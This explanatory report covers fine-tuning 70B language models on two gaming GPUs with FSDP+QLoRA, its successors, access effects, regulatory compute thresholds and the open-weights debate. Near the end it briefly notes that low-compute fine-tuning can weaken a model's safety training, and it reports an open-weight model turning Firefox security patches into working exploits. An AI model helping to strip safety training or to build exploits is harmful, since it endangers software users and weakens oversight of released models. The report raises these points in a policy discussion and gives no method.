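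Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, came closer to repeating the Orca-Math comparison. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100,000 maths examples, though from a different dataset, and tried a wide range of learning rates for LoRA, DoRA and three other variants. With each method at its best rate, all five scored within 0.43 points of each other. The gap was under 2 points on programming and on maths with a 13B model. In tests on Gemma 3 1B, DoRA's biggest advantage over LoRA on maths was 1.1 points, with a small adapter of rank 8.

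Many published improvements to LoRA may have the same weakness as the Orca-Math test. Lee and colleagues checked 64 papers and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants and likewise found that well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of them.

The evidence doesn't quite support the low learning rate as the cause of QDoRA's lead. When Lee and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B at nearly the same rate as Turgutlu, with a batch of 16, LoRA scored 9.8% and DoRA 9.9%, compared with their best scores of 20.0% and 21.0%. The low rate roughly halved both scores, so it should have hurt QDoRA as much as QLoRA. However, Lee and colleagues used 16-bit weights, and DoRA may be better than LoRA at compensating for errors in 4-bit ones. A difference between Answer.AI's implementations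 of the two methods could also explain the lead. Running both methods at several learning rates on the same 4-bit model would help separate these explanations.

Trying five learning rates on a 70B model, with 10,000 texts of 2,048 tokens, would take two and a half days on two 4090s. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) presents a way to predict how the best rate changes with adapter size, which could reduce the trial and error.

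Two methods can also produce different models with equal test scores. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, LoRA adds strong new directions, called "intruder dimensions", to the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning does not. LoRA models forget less of what they learned in pre-training than fully fine-tuned models, but intruder dimensions cause much of the forgetting that does occur. Scaling them down after training restored some of the lost ability with little effect on the new task. Fine-tuning a model several times in a row could do more harm, because intruder dimensions would accumulate.

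### Running the finished model

A QDoRA model generated text slowly without further processing. Turgutlu tested the 7B model on one A5000 with vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users. The version that kept its 4-bit weights and adapter separate produced 76 tokens a second. Merging the adapter into 16-bit weights raised this to 546. Turgutlu also quantized the merged model again with GPTQ and ran it with Marlin, a fast program for 4-bit multiplication. That version produced 1,122 tokens a second, about 15 times the original speed.

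Much of the delay came from immature software. vLLM did not yet support bitsandbytes, so Answer.AI wrote an experimental version that did. The GPU had to decode each layer's weights, combine them with the adapter and multiply, as separate operations. The experimental code also could not use CUDA graphs, an Nvidia feature that saves time by launching many operations together. A later open-source package, dorafactors, combines several DoRA steps into single GPU programs.

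Merging alone would not have let the desktop that trained a 70B model run it, because the merged 16-bit weights take up 140GB. The owner would have to quantize them again, which can change the model's answers. In Turgutlu's serving test, the separate version scored 0.24, the merged one 0.42 and the requantized one 0.38, but on only 50 problems. The first two should be almost the same model, so the wide gap between their scores suggests either chance or a fault in the experimental code.

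## How far did it spread the ability to adapt capable models?

When a technology gets cheaper, more people can use it, but those who already had it benefit too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate these two consequences for AI. In their model, an investment of i dollars in computing produces a model with performance p:

p = f(i)

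Cheaper hardware and better algorithms have two effects over time. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment achieves better performance. Large laboratories benefit from this too, so they can stay ahead and discover new capabilities first even as older ones spread. Their lead matters less where performance has a ceiling, as in recognizing handwritten digits.

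FSDP+QLoRA let cheaper cards do fine-tuning, though it did not reduce the number of operations required. Answer.AI compared its desktop with a $150,000 machine containing four H100s, but this comparison overstates how much the method widened access. According to Hugging Face's PEFT documentation, full fine-tuning of a 70B model had taken sixteen 80GB cards and LoRA with FSDP had taken eight, but QLoRA with a full copy of the model on each card had needed only "a couple". Even one 80GB card could hold the 35GB of 4-bit weights, so the minimum hardware price fell from about $40,000 for a single H100 to under $10,000 for a whole computer.

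The project also had a performance effect. QLoRA alone had let the owner of a 24GB card fine-tune a 33B model, and with the project's method, adding a second card raised the limit to 70B. Owners of data-centre cards gained less, because CPU offloading is of little use to them. The project therefore narrowed the gap in fine-tuning between small and large investors.

FSDP+QLoRA did not make pre-training similarly accessible. Answer.AI's software processes 477 tokens a second on two RTX 4090s, so it would take about 133 years to process the 2 trillion tokens on which Meta pre-trained Llama 2. Even that comparison is too favorable to the desktop, because the software trains only an adapter, and training all the weights would need far more memory. The home user's model is capable because Meta paid for pre-training and then released the weights. Pilz and colleagues treat such releases as a separate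 way for capabilities to spread, which lets others skip the investment altogether.

### Adoption

Answer.AI called its script an alpha release and advised anyone uncomfortable with debugging to wait a few months. An update to *You can now train a 70b language model at home* reported that the fine-tuning program Axolotl had already incorporated the code, and that people had used it to fine-tune Mixtral and other models. Hugging Face added support to its libraries, so their users could switch the method on with a few settings. Transformers loads the model, PEFT adds the adapters, Accelerate runs the job across several GPUs, and TRL manages the fine-tuning.

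Hugging Face also reproduced the main result. It fine-tuned Llama 2 70B with CPU offloading, processing two 2,048-token texts at a time on each GPU. The run used 19.6GB on each GPU and about 107GB of main memory. Without offloading, it used 35.6GB per GPU, which is too much for gaming cards.

In July 2026, the bitsandbytes documentation still included Hugging Face's *FSDP-QLoRA* guide, which credits the method to Answer.AI. Axolotl's documentation calls the method "essential" for fine-tuning models of 70B and above on consumer GPUs.

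This is good evidence that the software lasted, but weaker evidence that many people fine-tuned large models at home. Documentation doesn't show how many people used the software, and the same libraries run on rented data-centre cards. The bitsandbytes guide still used Llama 2 70B, a model from July 2023, as its example, so the guide may still have been there in 2026 partly because nobody had a reason to remove it.

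### Successors and the move to main memory

Later projects fine-tuned much larger models on gaming cards by relying more on the computer's CPU and main memory. In 2025, KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* described training adapters for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token. KTransformers keeps the attention parts of the model on the GPUs. The experts, which hold most of the parameters, stay in main memory, and the CPU does their calculations. Answer.AI's offloading instead copies every layer to the GPU before using it.

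The run used about 70GB of GPU memory and 1.2–1.3TB of main memory, and processed 40 tokens a second. At that speed, Answer.AI's standard job of 2.1 million tokens would take more than 14 hours, compared with 73 minutes for Llama 2 70B on two RTX 4090s. KVCache-AI advertised the method for two to four 24GB 4090s, but 70GB does not fit on two of them. The evaluation used a computer with a server processor and two 4090s modified from Nvidia's 24GB to 48GB each.

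Fine-tuning the larger model did seem worth the extra effort. On multiple-choice questions from AfriMed-QA, an African medical dataset, fine-tuning raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 58% to 79%, while a fine-tuned 14B model from the same family scored 48%. KVCache-AI warned that its tests were small and mostly used single datasets, so they show that the system works but not how much fine-tuning helps in general.

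Other projects dropped the adapter and trained all the weights. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) introduced SlideFormer, which passes the model through the GPU a few layers at a time. While the GPU calculates gradients for one layer, the CPU updates the weights of the layer the GPU has just finished. On a high-end PC with one RTX 4090 and 256GB of main memory, SlideFormer could fully fine-tune models of up to 24B parameters without losing speed. It could reach 90B by moving the optimizer state and activations to solid-state drives, which cut main-memory use by 60–80% but also reduced speed by 30–50%.

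Yuan and colleagues used MegaTrain to train a 120B model on one data-centre card, and also ran it on a 24GB RTX 3090. The largest model they reported on the RTX 3090 had 14B parameters and trained at 341 tokens a second. They measured about 104GB of main memory for that run, but their own count of 12 bytes per parameter comes to 168GB, so the 104GB figure may be incomplete.

*SlideDP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) extended the approach to several GPUs that share one copy of the weights in main memory. The team fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B on four 24GB RTX 4090s in a machine with 1TB of main memory. On smaller models, memory use grew by about 14GB per billion parameters. At that rate, a 72B model would need almost exactly what the machine had.

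| System | Largest model reported | What it trains | GPUs | Main memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSDP+QLoRA (2024) | 70B | Adapter on 4-bit weights | 2 × 24GB | just over 128GB at the start |
| KTransformers (2025) | 671B | Adapter on 16-bit weights | 2 × 48GB | 1.2–1.3TB |
| SlideFormer on a PC (2026) | 90B | All weights | 1 × 24GB | 256GB, plus solid-state drives |
| SlideDP on gaming cards (2026) | 72B | All weights | 4 × 24GB | 1TB |
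| MegaTrain (2026) | 120B | All weights | 1 × 141GB | 1.5TB |

The main obstacle in 2024 was GPU memory, but by 2026 it was mostly main memory, as Yuan and colleagues say directly of single-GPU training. The shift helps home users because main memory is cheaper and they can add more of it. Yang and Wen point out that the top gaming card went from 24GB in 2020 to only 32GB in 2025, while consumer computers came to support up to 256GB of main memory. But a terabyte needs a server or workstation. At the $5–12 per gigabyte that Yuan and colleagues give for server memory, the 1.3TB needed for DeepSeek-V3 would cost between $6,500 and $15,600, at least about as much as Answer.AI's entire desktop.

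### What did owning the hardware add?

Renting either kind of card cost a few dollars per run, so the project made little difference to that price. It mainly benefited people who wanted to own the machine.

One of these benefits is privacy. A clinic or law firm can fine-tune a model on confidential files without sending them to another company. Another is independence, since no provider can raise the price, refuse the job or shut down the service. Owners can also repeat a failed experiment for the price of electricity, which matters because fine-tuning usually takes several attempts. Answer.AI's main argument was that anyone should be able to adapt a model and so control how the AI they rely on behaves.

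Some groups value that control highly. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the organisation's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that built speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. That project had no connection with FSDP+QLoRA, but a rented service may not be acceptable for work of this kind.

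People can now also rent training for models too large for any desktop computer. Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* offers adapter training for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with about 2.8 trillion parameters, and prices a small run at about $65. The customer needs no GPU, but the company controls the hardware and at launch offered the service only as a private preview.

### Dependence on released weights

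Fine-tuning can teach a model a format, a style or a specialized task, but a model's general ability comes mostly from pre-training. In 2024 this kept the general ability of fine-tuned 70B models fairly low. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks into a score on which the best model of the period gets 100. Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. A fine-tuned 70B model can still be good enough for a narrow job, but someone who wanted a generally capable assistant was well behind the users of commercial models.

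Since then, smaller models have improved so much that home users often don't need a 70B model. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one top gaming card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32B model released that July, scored 74% on a difficult science test, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Epoch AI cautioned that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular benchmarks. The finding is about running models, which takes less memory than fine-tuning them, but QLoRA can fine-tune a 32B model on one 24GB card without Answer.AI's software. For many users, better small models probably did more than FSDP+QLoRA to spread the ability to adapt capable AI.

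The best open-weight models have since become too large for two gaming cards. When Answer.AI released its software, two cards could handle leading open-weight models such as Llama 2 70B and Mixtral. Llama 3.1 405B, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists among the key releases of July 2024, takes up about 200GB at 4 bits. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, would take up 1.4TB, or 29 times the combined memory of two 24GB cards.

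Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones therefore describe what people can download, not what they can fine-tune at home. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Epoch AI, using its own index, had found an average lag of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) put the gap at 8–10 months on private benchmarks, which developers cannot see in advance, and 4–6 months on public ones.

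### Compute thresholds

Some AI laws use the number of operations in training to decide which models to regulate, and home fine-tuning falls far below their limits. With QLoRA and gradient checkpointing, each token takes about 6 operations per parameter: 2 for the forward pass, 2 for rerunning it, and 2 for passing gradients back through the frozen weights. Fine-tuning a 70B model at 477 tokens a second therefore takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 6 × 10²¹ in a year of continuous running. Pre-training also takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, so Llama 2 70B needed about 8.4 × 10²³. The year of fine-tuning is 0.75% of that, and Answer.AI's standard job is about one-millionth of it.

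The European Union's AI Act places duties, such as keeping technical documentation, on companies that provide general-purpose models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Two RTX 4090s would need about 44 years to do a third of the computing that went into Llama 2 70B.

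California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set a much higher bar. It would have covered a fine-tuned model only if the original took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. The desktop would need nearly 5,000 years to perform that much fine-tuning. Below those thresholds, the bill would have treated the fine-tuned model as a derivative of the original, whose developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause catastrophic harm.

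Neither rule would have burdened the hobbyists that Answer.AI had in mind. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour changes. After Fireworks AI trained adapters for a few dozen steps, Kimi K3 went from reaching the goal in about half of its attempts at a simple navigation game to reaching it in nearly all of them. Fine-tuning that uses little computing can also weaken a model's safety training. Regulators who rely on thresholds therefore have to address harmful modifications separately, through duties on the developers who release weights or laws on how people use them.

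### The dispute over wide access

Answer.AI argued that being able to use other people's models "is not enough", and that people should be able to build them too. Howard had made a broader political argument in a 2023 essay opposing proposals to license powerful AI models. He argued that if AI becomes very powerful, restricting it to a few companies and governments would give them power over everyone else, while broad access would let society use the same tools to defend itself. When he criticized SB 1047 in 2024, he wanted lawmakers to regulate the deployment of AI systems, not the release of weights, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot guarantee what others will do with it.

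Pilz and colleagues expect that stronger models could find and fix security flaws before weaker models exploit them, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers. Even with wide access, the largest investors stay in the lead because of the performance effect. The desktop gave people control over a copy of Llama 2, but they still depended on Meta and a few other companies for new models.

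The main argument against wide access is that nobody can recall released weights. A company that offers a model through its own servers can monitor use, block a customer or withdraw the model when it discovers a danger. Pilz and colleagues call the release of weights "irreversible proliferation". They want large developers to test for dangerous capabilities first and use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. By the estimates above, that time is now three to ten months.

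Recent evidence supports this concern. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. That supports caution about releasing weights, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuning software. The release was the irreversible step, and people could already fine-tune released models on rented machines for a few dollars. FSDP+QLoRA also let them do this on their own computers, where no provider could notice. How much that helped malicious users depends on how closely providers check what their customers train, and if providers rarely check, it helped hardly at all.

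American policy has so far favoured access to open models. In September 2026 Mozilla reported that policymakers in Washington had debated banning them and decided against it.
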